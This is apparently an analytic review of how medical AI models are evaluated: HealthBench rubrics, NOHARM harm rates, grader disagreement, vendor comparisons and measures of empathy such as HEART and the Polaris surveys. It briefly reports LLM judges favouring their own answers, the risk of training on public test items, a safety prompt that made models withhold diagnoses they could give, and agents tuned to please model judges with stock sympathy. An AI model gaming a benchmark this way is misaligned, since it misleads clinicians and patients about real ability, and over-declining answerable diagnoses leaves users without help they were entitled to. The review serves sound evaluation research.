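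GPT-5.5 beats GPT-6 Astra on HealthBench by 1.5 points before the scores are adjusted for length, but GPT-6 Astra wins by 1.8 afterward. I don't think this makes the adjustment wrong, since a short reply that contains nearly as much is usually more useful. But OpenAI chose the size of the penalty and also developed both models, so it is good that it publishes both sets of scores. It also corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores nearly three weeks after publication because it had misconfigured the original test.

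All three models score about 95.5 on the Consensus set, so it no longer distinguishes between them. The remaining 4.5 points could still include dangerous failures, such as missed emergencies.

OpenAI now thinks that the best models are close to a "noise ceiling" on HealthBench as a whole. At this ceiling, models lose marks mainly because of flaws and disagreements in the marking. The ceiling can be near 60 out of 100 because a rubric can easily ask for more than a sensible reply would contain.

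OpenAI recommends HealthBench Professional instead, which it released in April 2026 with a version of ChatGPT for clinicians. The benchmark covers consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research, and physicians wrote the conversations, according to Becker's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. OpenAI says gains on it have predicted gains on the company's private tests much better. Scores also differ more between models, with GPT-6 Astra 12.9 points ahead of GPT-5.5. But the users in this benchmark are professionals, so it can't replace HealthBench as a test of how a model talks to patients.

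### Objections to the rubrics

Doctors wrote HealthBench's criteria from their own judgement. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a competing benchmark, objects that they didn't explain the weights or link the criteria to medical evidence, so readers can't tell whether a "correct" answer follows the guidelines. GAPS generates its rubrics automatically from guidelines, which makes the rubrics easier to check. But guidelines don't cover many of the questions patients ask, and a doctor's judgement may be the best standard available for those.

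Guidelines also differ between countries. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, points out that HealthBench doesn't specifically cover China's guidelines, although its doctors came from 60 countries. A model could therefore lose marks for recommending the treatment that is standard where the patient lives. ClinConsensus also avoids the problem in the warfarin example by requiring replies to reach a threshold, so strengths in one part of a reply don't simply offset gaps in another.

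The wording of a criterion can change the score. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) found pervasive flaws in the rubrics of three clinical benchmarks. One flaw is bundling several demands into a single criterion. Suppose a criterion gives 9 points for mentioning vomiting, confusion and drowsiness. A reply that mentions only two of them gets nothing if the grader requires all three, but gets 9 points if the grader accepts any one. Splitting the criterion into three parts worth 3 points each gives the reply 6 points either way. The study tests the effect of bundling by splitting such criteria while keeping the replies and the grader the same.

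HealthBench also grades only one reply per conversation. A model can earn points for asking the woman on warfarin whether she has vomited, but the test ends before she answers, so it doesn't show what the model would do if she said yes. OpenAI runs longer tests for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. In these, a program plays a difficult user and responds to what the model says, and the grading covers every reply. The GPT-6 Astra card reports no similar test for physical illness.

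Finally, OpenAI wrote the benchmark, supplies the grader and competes for the top score. But it has published the conversations, rubrics and grading code, which allowed outsiders to find many of these problems. The drawback of publication is that other developers can train on the questions, deliberately or not.

Hospitals also need to test models on work that HealthBench hardly covers. Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) built *MedHELM*, Stanford's collection of benchmarks, for this purpose. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025), a study of AI leaderboards, counts 35 benchmarks in it. The tasks fall into five groups: clinical decisions, communication with patients, writing notes, research, and administration. A hospital that wants a model to write notes can therefore look at the scores for notes rather than a general medical score. Some datasets are private, which makes the results harder to reproduce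 but keeps the questions out of training data. Stanford decides which models to test, so a company can't simply submit its product.

### NOHARM: counting dangerous recommendations

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a reply could severely harm someone who followed it exactly, rather than how many good things the reply contained.

The researchers started with 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford, in which primary care doctors asked specialists for advice about patients. They developed 100 cases from these, ten in each of ten specialties, and changed details to protect the patients. To list everything a doctor might plausibly do in each case, including bad ideas, they collected 17,278 suggested actions from eight language models and merged them into 4,249.

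A panel of 29 physicians rated the actions, three to each one, on a scale from 1 to 9:

- A score of 7 to 9 means a doctor should take the action, so leaving it out is a harm of omission.
- A score of 1 to 3 means a doctor should not take it, so recommending it is a harm of commission.
- A score of 4 to 6 means the action is debatable, and neither choice counts as a harm.

Scores of 1 and 9 indicate severe harm, 2 and 8 moderate harm, and 3 and 7 mild harm. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe, so the severe-harm rate is fairly conservative.

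This method produced the rates that Klaus and MacCarthy cited, which ranged from 2.9% of cases for the best clinical tool to 24.6% for the worst general model. GPT-5.5's rate was 8.9%. In the latest version of the paper, omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

For comparison, Wu and colleagues calculated that doing nothing at all could cause severe harm in 37% of cases. Every model did better than that, which matters where patients wait months for a specialist. But GPT-5.5's severe error rate of 8.9% looks worse against this baseline, because a severe omission was possible in only those 37% of cases. If all of its severe errors were omissions, it left out something critical in about a quarter of those cases.

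NOHARM also has an overall score, which is the F1 of precision and recall. Precision is the weighted share of a model's recommendations that were appropriate, and recall is the weighted share of the appropriate actions that it recommended. In the weighting, a moderate error counts 8 times as much as a mild one, and a severe error counts 24 times as much as a mild one.

These weights would reverse the result for the woman on warfarin. If missing the emergency visit is a severe error, failing to warn her about ibuprofen is moderate, and omitting the paracetamol advice or either of the two questions is mild, the weights add up to 24 + 8 + 3 = 35. Reply A, which HealthBench's formula scored at 75%, has a recall of 11/35, or 31%. Reply B, which scored 45%, has a recall of 32/35, or 91%. Reply A also counts as a failure in the severe-harm rate because it misses the emergency visit, however good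 the rest of it is.

The grader here is a pair of Google models. One matches the recommendations in a reply to the list of actions, and the other checks the matches. The researchers compared the grader with three physicians on 1,410 judgements, measuring agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.804 between the grader and the physicians, and 0.784 among the physicians themselves. OpenAI's models still did best among the general models when Claude and Gemini graded them, so grader bias in their favour can't be the main reason for their lead.

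NOHARM's biggest problem is its very literal grader. If a reply implies an action without stating it, the grader often counts an omission. Many omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, which a specialist might reasonably leave to the patient's own doctor. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against reading their rates as the frequency of harm in real clinics. A severe omission is dangerous only if nobody else thinks of the missing step.

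The researchers also checked whether models had learned the test. They kept 70% of the cases private and deliberately trained a small model on the public ones. It did almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones, and none of the products they tested showed that pattern. They also made 1,000 variants of the cases by changing details that shouldn't affect the advice, such as adding an unrelated illness to the patient's history. Every model did worse on the variants.

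The researchers ran a randomised study in which 101 generalist physicians each worked on six cases, some with AI and some without. The doctors scored higher with AI, but still below the best models working alone. They sent the assistant an average of 1.8 messages per case when they used it, and often left its good suggestions out of their plans. If they had added all its suggestions to their own ideas, they would have scored higher than both they and the assistant actually did. However, the same literal grader scored the doctors' free-text plans, and busy people may not write down things they consider obvious.

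### A safety gain that depended on the grader

Developers often use a grader to measure whether a change has made a model safer. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) shows how much the result can depend on the choice of grader.

Afrasyab, a physician, instructed four models to list the evidence they had and lacked before answering, and to avoid a firm diagnosis or treatment if they lacked too much. Each model answered 300 questions, many with key details removed, both with and without this instruction. A reply counted as unsafe if it gave a definite answer without enough information and didn't state the uncertainty or ask for what was missing.

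GPT-5.4-nano, the main grader, rated 49.3% of replies unsafe without the instruction and 24.7% with it, a drop of 24.6 points. When Claude Sonnet 5 graded the same replies with the same rubric, the drop was 13.1 points, about half as large. Across all 3,534 replies that both models graded, GPT-5.4-nano rated 1,147 unsafe that Sonnet rated safe, and the reverse was true of only 15.

Clinicians who didn't know either grader's verdict then reviewed some of the replies. In all 46 disputed cases that they could judge, they agreed with Sonnet that the reply was safe. In a separate sample, GPT-5.4-nano caught all six replies that most of the clinicians called unsafe, but it also flagged 45% of the safe ones. It can therefore screen for unsafe replies reasonably well, but counting its flags would overestimate how common they are.

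Even Sonnet's figure may be too large. The clinicians found 6.7% of a sample of 120 replies unsafe. If half of the replies came from each version of the prompt, the instruction could at most have cut the unsafe rate from 13.4% to zero, and it surely didn't eliminate every unsafe reply. The sample is small, so the true rate could be noticeably higher, but a reduction of 24.7 points looks very unlikely by the clinicians' standard.

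The instruction still had a real effect. To test whether GPT-5.4-nano was giving better grades just for the new headings, Afrasyab kept the headings but told the models to commit to an answer. The share of replies graded unsafe rose to 79.8%, so the grades depended on what the replies said, not on their layout.

Along with this gain, correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3% on cases with enough information for a diagnosis, because the models now often declined to give one. A safety score alone would not show this drop. GPT-5.5's rate fell by only 2 points, but Gemini 3.5 Flash's fell from 75% to 17%. A third model graded these diagnoses and no clinician checked its grades, so the exact numbers may be off for the same reason as the other numbers.

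Human graders can also be unreliable. One of the three physicians marked 5.8% of the replies in one set as unsafe, then 87.8% in another, and gave nearly identical reasons for 79 of the 90 verdicts in the second set. Afrasyab excluded the physician's marks for that second set.

### Outsiders test the commercial tools

Companies that sell AI to doctors usually publish their own results. *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, is an independent comparison by researchers at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York. They compared three general-purpose models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2) with two tools made for clinicians, UpToDate Expert AI and OpenEvidence, and the general-purpose models did better.

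EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports scores on questions from HealthBench. Among general models, GPT scored 88.0%, Gemini 79.3% and Claude 77.0%, while the medical tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate scored 62.6% and 61.3%. The general models also scored higher on licensing exam questions. The HealthBench scores are clearly not on the same scale as OpenAI's, since GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model, scores 58.3 in its system card.

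According to the published *Peer Review File*, GPT-4.1 was the only grader in the first draft. One reviewer objected that OpenAI had therefore made the benchmark, the grader and one of the leading models. The researchers replaced GPT-4.1 with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. These were also the three general models being tested, so each helped grade its own answers, while the clinical tools had no vote. The reviewer called the panel an improvement but noted that some circularity remained.

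A better response was to add human judges. The researchers collected 100 questions that clinicians had put to NYU Langone's internal version of GPT, and 12 physicians rated the answers without knowing which system had written them. Three physicians rated each answer from six systems, which makes 1,800 ratings. The average scores, from 1 to 4, were:

| System | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Gemini | 3.62 |
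| GPT | 3.54 |
| Claude | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 |

All 12 physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools. This is much stronger evidence than the HealthBench scores, because no model did the grading and the questions weren't public. OpenEvidence was particularly weak on clarity, averaging 2.84.

The vendors criticised the study. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports that OpenEvidence asked the journal to retract the paper, citing contaminated benchmarks and "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest". OpenEvidence said the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product, and that it had refused. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, replied that they stood by the study and had disclosed their interests as the rules required. UpToDate objected that the sample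 was small, that the study lacked a rigorous clinical standard, and that others couldn't reproduce the test. The researchers had published the scoring rubric but only some of the 100 questions.

The contamination complaint is fair for HealthBench and the exam questions, but it doesn't apply to the private test sets. Those sets are open to UpToDate's complaint about reproducibility, so it's hard to satisfy both companies at once.

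Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) soon found the opposite in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers to questions in their own specialties. OpenEvidence's win rate on accuracy was 24.7 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5's win rate was 21.1 points lower than its loss rate. OpenEvidence also came first on usefulness, sources, ease of checking and completeness.

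None of the researchers worked for OpenEvidence, but the company supplied the questions from its own platform, sent out the surveys and paid the physicians. OpenEvidence's lead was smaller among physicians who had no account with it and on questions from HealthBench, though it still came first. Answer length also mattered. Every system did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer one, and GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons. The median physician took 127 seconds per comparison, which is enough time to form an impression of both answers but not to look up their claims.

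Each study took its questions from the users of one of the competing products. Clinicians probably ask a general chatbot different things from a medical search tool, and each kind of product may do best on its own users' questions. The versions of the models also differed. I would not trust either ranking for a hospital whose doctors ask other kinds of questions.

Feng and colleagues also had three of the models judge the same pairs as the physicians. The models mostly agreed with the physicians about which system was best but not about the order of the rest. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and its rankings had a negative correlation with the physicians', −0.20. The correlation was still negative, −0.07, when the three judges were combined. These results cast doubt on the NYU researchers' panel of three models, but not on their 12 physicians.

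Neither comparison provides much evidence about danger. The NYU physicians flagged harmful content and invented facts separately, and found no significant difference between the systems. But the test had only 100 questions. By the rule of three, a system that gave no harmful answers in the test could still give them to 3% of such questions in use. NOHARM did find a difference, in favour of the clinical tools. It also had only 100 basic cases, but specialists had decided in advance which errors in each case could cause severe harm.

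## How is bedside manner measured?

Researchers mostly measure bedside manner by asking someone how a conversation felt. They may ask the patient, an actor playing the patient, a doctor who has read the transcript, or another language model, and these judges can disagree. A claim that a model is "more empathetic than doctors" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who judged the conversations and whether they read them, heard them or took part in them.

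### Questionnaires and skills exams

One widely used questionnaire for human clinicians is the Consultation and Relational Empathy (CARE) measure, which Stewart Mercer and colleagues published in Scotland in 2004. After an appointment, the patient rates the clinician from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent) on ten items, for a total between 10 and 50. The items include making the patient feel at ease, really listening, showing care and compassion, explaining things clearly and helping the patient take control.

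A single patient's rating isn't very informative, because some people give every doctor top marks and others have just had bad news. Mercer's group recommended averaging scores from about 50 patients for each doctor.

Medical schools and licensing bodies more often use a skills exam called the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE). The candidate goes from room to room, meeting actors with scripted illnesses, while an examiner fills in a marking scale. Every candidate meets the same patients, which makes comparisons fairer than ratings from each doctor's own patients would. However, the examiner can only mark what the candidate visibly does. A candidate can learn to say "that must be very hard for you" at the right moment without having listened, and a language model can learn this even more easily.

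### Hippocratic AI's scores in 2023

Hippocratic AI's launch release gave scores on five measures of bedside manner:

| Measure | GPT-4 | Hippocratic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Shows empathy | 68.3% | 75.0% |
| Shows care and compassion | 75.0% | 85.0% |
| Makes the patient feel at ease | 29.2% | 57.5% |
| Takes a personal interest in the patient's life | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| Helps the patient take control | 61.7% | 65.0% |

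Three of the five labels nearly match items in the CARE measure, so the company may have started from it, which would have been sensible. But the company doesn't explain in its release who judged the replies, what they read or how a reply earned a mark. The scores for helping the patient take control are consistent with a 60-mark test on which Hippocratic AI's model got 39 and GPT-4 got 37. A two-mark lead could easily be luck. The lead on making the patient feel at ease is probably too big to be luck, though the company's model still missed more than two fifths of the marks.

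The company said it would release the benchmark "for the entire community to use", but it does not appear to have made it public. Its current benchmark page uses a different test, HEART.

### Comparing written replies

The study that drew wide attention to chatbot empathy came out a few weeks before Hippocratic AI's launch. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) took 195 questions from a Reddit forum where verified doctors answer members of the public, and put them to ChatGPT. For each question, three licensed health professionals compared the doctor's answer with ChatGPT's without being told which was which.

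The professionals preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of the 585 comparisons. They rated 45.1% of its answers as empathetic or very empathetic, but only 4.6% of the doctors' answers.

Those doctors are a weak comparison. They were volunteers answering strangers in their spare time, and their typical answer was about 52 words long, compared with 211 for ChatGPT. Nobody had asked them to be comforting, and such short answers left little room for it. The difference in length may also have helped the judges guess which answers came from a machine. The judges were co-authors of the study, not the patients who had asked the questions. The study is good evidence that ChatGPT could write a kind reply in late 2022, but weak evidence that it was kinder than a doctor with a patient in the room.

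Most later studies had similar results. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, reviewed 15 studies, and 13 found the chatbot significantly more empathetic. The two exceptions were both in dermatology. The reviewers could combine results from 13 of the 15 studies, and found a standardised mean difference of 0.87 in the chatbots' favour (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). The standardised mean difference is the gap between the two average ratings divided by the typical spread of the ratings. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.87 means that a randomly chosen chatbot reply would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen human reply about 73% of the time.

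That is a large effect, but the studies share weaknesses that combining them can't remove. Nearly all of them compared written replies, so the clinicians couldn't use their voices or faces, and the judges were often people other than the patient. The combined studies also used ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which are now old models.

### Readability and tone

The result also depends on which doctors' writing the researchers use. Barone, Di Serio and colleagues (2026), in *Can "AI" be a Doctor?*, avoided social media and took 50 questions and answers from US National Institutes of Health websites and 50 from a service where doctors answer patients online. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered the questions in their default style and again with instructions to be empathetic. The models also rewrote the doctors' answers.

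Most of the scoring was automatic. For readability, the researchers used the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

A text with 15 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word has a reading grade of 8. With 25 words per sentence and 1.9 syllables per word, the grade is 16.6, roughly university graduate level. Doctors' answers averaged between 11.5 and 12.5, while the default answers from GPT-5 and Claude reached 16.9 to 17.6. Many patients would struggle to read those answers, even if they were kindly worded. Asking GPT-5 for empathy lowered its reading level by up to 6.9 grades.

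Barone and colleagues also report that the default models were more emotionally negative than doctors. A program that classifies tone rated 43% to 45% of the models' answers "very negative", compared with 37% of the doctors'. The exact percentages are consistent with 51 answers per group, so the difference is only three or four answers. It is also unclear how well tone measures bedside manner here, because an honest answer about pancreatic cancer may read as very negative.

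The rewritten answers did best overall. They stayed closest to the doctors' meaning and were easier to read, and patients preferred them for clarity and emotional tone. This is a promising use of a language model because the doctor still supplies the medical content. However, the researchers measured closeness of meaning with a program that compares whole texts, which they acknowledge can miss a wrong dose. They also simulated the assessment by medical experts, so a clinician would still need to check a rewritten answer before a patient relied on it.

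### Actors as patients

Google tested its diagnostic chatbot AMIE, short for Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, with a version of the OSCE (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, *Nature*, 2025). For each of 159 scenarios from Canada, the UK and India, an actor had one text chat with AMIE and another with one of 20 primary care doctors, without knowing which was which.

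The actors then rated both conversations on scales made for human doctors. Some items came from a questionnaire that Britain's General Medical Council designed for patients, and others from PACES, a practical exam for British hospital doctors. The items covered politeness, listening, explaining the condition and treatment, and whether the actor would be happy to see the doctor again. Specialist doctors separately read the transcripts and rated the diagnosis, treatment plan and communication.

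AMIE did better than the doctors on 25 of the actors' 26 measures and on 30 of the specialists' 32. This is stronger evidence than Ayers and colleagues had, because the conversations went back and forth, the doctors were trying to do well, and the actors rated conversations they had taken part in. But the actors' 26 measures aren't independent, because an actor who enjoyed a conversation will probably give it good marks for politeness, listening and honesty.

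The format also favoured AMIE. Few doctors are used to taking a medical history by typing, and a program can produce three considerate paragraphs in the time it takes a doctor to type one line. Over text, doctors couldn't show attention as they can in a clinic, by looking up from the screen or waiting while someone cries. The actors were not ill, so they had less reason to care whether the doctor hurried them. Google has since tried AMIE with real patients.

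### Surveys after phone calls

After the 2024 test calls with Polaris and with human nurses, Mukherjee and colleagues asked the clinicians who had played the patients four questions about bedside manner:

| Question | Human nurses, rated by nurses | Polaris, rated by nurses | Polaris, rated by physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the nurse or AI listen to you? | 94.5% | 89.8% | 89.6% |
| Did you feel that they cared about you? | 89.8% | 88.2% | 86.8% |
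| Did you feel comfortable confiding in them? | 88.8% | 88.9% | 88.5% |
| Did they get to know you as a person? | 57.6% | 78.4% | 74.7% |
| Average of all four | 82.7% | 86.3% | 84.9% |
| Average of the first three | 91.0% | 88.9% | 88.3% |

Polaris has the higher average across all four questions, but the nurses have the higher average without the last one, so the company's claim of better bedside manner depends on that question. The average gives all four questions equal weight, which may not suit every call. Someone with chronic kidney disease who gets a call every week may want the caller to know her as a person, while someone who needs instructions for tomorrow's colonoscopy may care much more about whether the caller listens.

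The gap of about 21 points on the last question is probably real, but it may not show how well human nurses can do. The nurses had a list of things to cover and may have stuck to it, while the company had trained Polaris to build rapport. Nurses who had been told to chat might have done much better. The other gaps are small enough that, with only 60 people rating the nurses, they could be due to chance.

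Other answers in the survey were mixed too. The raters scored Polaris slightly higher than the nurses overall (8.19 against 8.04 out of 10), but they were more willing to take another call from a nurse (92.3% against 89.0%). When asked whether the caller was "as effective as a nurse", they gave Polaris 85.7% and the actual nurses only 87.3%. Since even actual nurses fell short of 100%, the raters must have been comparing the caller with a good nurse, which makes Polaris's score look better.

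The survey did have two strengths that most studies of written replies lack: its raters heard a voice and knew when they were talking to an AI, as patients should.

The company has since given Polaris a memory of earlier calls, which should help it get to know people. In their 2026 paper, Mukherjee and colleagues describe a man who hopes to live long enough to see his daughter's wedding. An agent without special training reminds him of the wedding to get him to use his blood pressure cuff, which sounds pushy. The trained agent agrees that the cuff is annoying, mentions that he wants to be there for his family, and asks how he thinks about the trade-off. A checklist that covered only whether the agent remembered the daughter would miss this difference in manner.

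Calls were about two and a half minutes longer for each additional time the agent referred to a memory, while satisfaction stayed the same. The company treats the longer calls as a sign of deeper engagement. But a longer call also gives the agent more chances to mention something it remembers, so call length may explain the references.

### Voice and timing

A reply that reads well can sound cold if the voice is flat or the answer comes late. In conversation, people usually leave about a fifth of a second between turns. Recognising the patient's speech and producing the agent's voice also take time, so Mukherjee and colleagues aim for the main language model to begin its reply within about half a second. They report a typical delay of 0.4 seconds for the language model in Polaris 4.0.

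To make the voice warmer, the company recorded a professional actor in situations such as reassuring someone before a procedure. It then had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro compare the new voice with the old one on qualities such as warmth, clarity and empathetic tone. Gemini rated the new voice better in two thirds of trials. The company says that human raters who heard a sample of the recordings strongly agreed, but it gives no figures for them. The test compared the new voice only with the old one, so it can't show how Polaris sounds compared with a nurse.

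### What real patients say

The 2026 paper also includes ratings from real patients at WellSpan Health, a health system in Pennsylvania and Maryland. In a pilot that prepared people for colonoscopies, 460 patients rated how likely they were to recommend the agent, averaging 8.65 out of 10. In their comments, patients often mentioned its empathy and patience, and liked being able to ask as many questions as they wanted.

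The agent had contacted 1,627 patients, all of whom had opted in to the coaching. Of these, 72% gave no rating, and only 30.8% completed a full conversation. People who disliked the agent were probably more likely to hang up, and so less likely to give a rating. If the patients who gave no rating would have given an average of 6, the overall average would be about 6.7.

Ratings were even higher, above 9, when the agent called women with the results of their mammograms. But all of these results were normal, so patients may have been responding more to the good news than to the agent's manner. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that patients' satisfaction was comparable to or better than benchmarks for human care. To establish that, WellSpan would need to have staff make some of the same calls and give those patients the same survey.

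### HEART

Hippocratic AI now measures empathy with *HEART* (Iyer, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that compares short replies from people and language models to someone in distress. Two of the six authors, Kriti Aggarwal (the corresponding author) and Subhabrata Mukherjee (lead author of the Polaris papers), work at Hippocratic AI. The other four are at Stanford, the University of California, San Diego, and the University of Texas at Austin. The company therefore helped design the test, on which its own model came second to GPT-5.

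The researchers started with a public collection of conversations in which one crowd worker described a problem and another tried to help. They cut 280 conversations off at an emotional moment, just before the helper's reply. They also had a language model rewrite 20 more so that the person seeking help became angry or resistant. Twelve people, some of them clinicians, wrote new replies, with three people replying to each conversation. The language models replied to the same conversations, and all replies had to be one to three sentences long.

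Judges then compared the replies two at a time. HEART has five dimensions:

- Human alignment: the reply sounds like something a thoughtful person would say.
- Empathic responsiveness: it acknowledges the person's feelings without judging or belittling them.
- Attunement: it picks up on the details of what they said instead of offering generic reassurance.
- Resonance: it moves the conversation forward, for example with a useful question.
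- Task-following: it stays within the helper's role and respects safety limits.

The language model judges used these dimensions, but the human judges just chose the reply they thought was better. When the human judges compared a person's reply with a model's, they preferred the model's 46.8% of the time and the person's 35.8%, and called the rest ties. The human entry on the leaderboard uses the best of the three human replies to each conversation, which makes it a fairly strong baseline.

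The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, as chess does. Polaris 4.0 has 1,604 points, GPT-5 has 1,612 and the best human replies have 1,510. By the paper's formula, Polaris should beat the best human reply about 63% of the time and lose to GPT-5 slightly more than half the time. But the ratings don't match the win rates listed beside them. At its rating, GPT-5 should beat an average system about 66% of the time, but its listed win rate is 85.9%. The win rates come from the language-model judges. If the ratings come from people, as one part of the paper suggests, the systems differ much less in people's judgments than in those of the language-model judges.

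The paper has other inconsistencies. It gives the number of human judges as both 15 and eight. According to the paper, judges could not choose a tie, but 17.4% of the comparisons between people and models were ties. These inconsistencies don't invalidate the results, but they make it hard to tell exactly how the researchers got them.

The human and language-model judges agreed on 78.7% of comparisons, about as often as people agreed with each other (79.5%). When the human judges had no clear favourite, agreement fell to 61.3%. When the models disagreed with people, they more often chose warm but generic replies, such as "I'm really sorry you're feeling this way." A company that tuned its agent to score well with the model judges could therefore end up with more stock sympathy and less attention to what the patient said.

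People also helped in a wider range of ways and more often adapted to the situation, while the models relied heavily on reassurance and encouragement. In the 20 hostile conversations, people were more likely to name the tension or set a boundary, and the leading models lost their advantage. Twenty conversations are too few to measure this well, and it would be worth testing many more because patients who are frightened or in pain do get angry.

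HEART's main limitation for healthcare is that its conversations aren't clinical. It excludes explicit plans for self-harm and moments that need specialised clinical knowledge. A high score shows that a model can write a good reply to a student overwhelmed with work, but not that it can tell a patient her kidneys are getting worse in a way she understands and can bear.

The person in distress also never gets to reply in these tests. *Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories* tries to fix this with a benchmark that tracks how a user's emotional state changes during a conversation. It includes 328 emotional situations and 1,152 events that disturb the user, and it scores models on whether they improve and steady the user's mood. This is closer to what a good clinician does, although the simulated mood may not match how a real person would feel.

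### How the company reports its HEART scores

Hippocratic AI's 2026 paper reports Polaris's HEART scores under different names. The table below matches them by their numbers, which are identical in the two papers, and adds GPT-5's scores from Iyer and colleagues:

| Dimension in HEART | Name in the Polaris paper | GPT-4o | Polaris 4.0 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alignment | Conversation naturalness | 40.9 | 79.1 | 62.9 |
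| Empathic responsiveness | Empathetic intelligence | 41.1 | 78.7 | 68.9 |
| Attunement | Emotional de-escalation | 50.7 | 77.2 | 91.3 |
| Resonance | Likeability and engagement | 46.0 | 85.9 | 74.7 |
| Task-following | Instruction and task-following | 63.9 | 71.3 | 89.5 |

The new names matter because some describe different skills. De-escalation means calming someone who is angry or agitated, while attunement means noticing the details of what they said. Iyer and colleagues acknowledge that HEART doesn't yet measure the ability to stay engaged with strong emotion while setting boundaries, which is much of de-escalation. A hospital that read only the Polaris paper could mistakenly conclude that the company had tested how its agent handles angry patients.

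The paper's results table compares Polaris only with GPT-4o, which the company chose because many voice agents use it. GPT-4o is a reasonable baseline for a voice product, and GPT-5 is slower to reply. But GPT-5 scored higher on attunement and much higher on task-following, which includes safety limits. Mukherjee and colleagues also describe attunement and empathic responsiveness as Polaris's strongest dimensions, but its two highest scores are for resonance and human alignment.

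Hippocratic AI's benchmark page for Polaris 5.0 changes the names again, listing the results under "Clinical Conversational EQ". The examples include someone nervous about six final exams and someone who wants to declutter a house. The company now uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose the better reply in each pair, having checked the model's judgements against those of human raters. The company's tests average about 160 samples per task. With that many, an 80% win rate has a margin of error of about six points either way, so small leads could be due to chance.

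Iyer and colleagues advise against using HEART scores as marketing claims without clear documentation of the test conditions and the human comparison. The company publishes its method, an improvement on 2023. It would follow the advice more closely if it kept the original names and listed the human score next to its own.

### Whose idea of empathy?

HEART also uses English conversations and, as the paper notes, Western norms of emotional support. A reply that names a patient's fear may seem perceptive to one person and intrusive to another. Some patients want a doctor to discuss bad news with the family first, while others would see this as a betrayal. Hippocratic AI has adapted its voice to Spanish and several kinds of Arabic, but replies in the right accent can still fail to comfort people from that culture. To test this, the company would need ratings from patients who speak those languages,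 and a questionnaire written for Scottish clinics may not cover what matters most to them.

Patients and clinicians may want different things from a call, even within one culture. A nurse who plays a patient knows what the call should cover and may admire an agent that covers it all, while a real patient may remember only that the call was too long.

### The effect of an AI label

People also rate the same words differently when they think a machine wrote them. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed identical medical advice to 2,280 people across two experiments. They told some people that it came from a doctor, some that it came from an AI, and others that it came from a doctor using AI. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they were told AI was involved, even alongside a doctor.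 They were also less willing to follow it.

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) found a similar effect outside medicine, in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*. People who had described a difficult situation felt more heard after an AI's reply than after a person's, but they felt less heard when they believed the reply came from an AI.

These experiments are a problem for studies like those on ChatGPT and AMIE, in which the judges didn't know who had written what. Blinding is the right way to compare the words themselves, but a patient-facing agent should tell people that it is an AI, and its words may then seem less caring than they did in the test. A developer should therefore run both a blinded test and one that reveals the source, to see how patients are likely to receive the words.

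The penalty may shrink as people get used to talking to machines. It also varies with what people want. Someone embarrassed about a symptom may prefer to describe it to a program, while someone who has just lost a baby may find sympathy from a program insulting, however well worded.

### Does good bedside manner improve health?

Hippocratic AI listed bedside manner as one of its three grounds, arguing that manner affects patients' outcomes. Decent evidence supports this for human clinicians, but the effects are mostly modest. *Physician Communication and Patient Adherence to Treatment* (Zolnierek and DiMatteo, 2009) combined more than 100 studies and found that patients whose doctors communicated poorly had a 19% higher risk of not following their treatment. Most of those studies were observational, so some of the link may exist because doctors find it easier to communicate with patients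 who already cooperate.

Randomised trials avoid that problem. *Effects of empathic and positive communication in healthcare consultations* (Howick, Moscrop and colleagues, 2018) combined seven trials that tried to make practitioners more empathetic. Their patients did slightly better, mostly on pain, with a standardised difference of 0.18. This means that a random patient of a more empathetic practitioner would do better than a random patient of an ordinary one about 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The benefit is worth having, especially as kindness has few side effects, but it is far smaller than the gap of 0.87 between chatbots' and clinicians' empathy ratings. Making replies seem much more empathetic may therefore improve health only slightly, or not at all.

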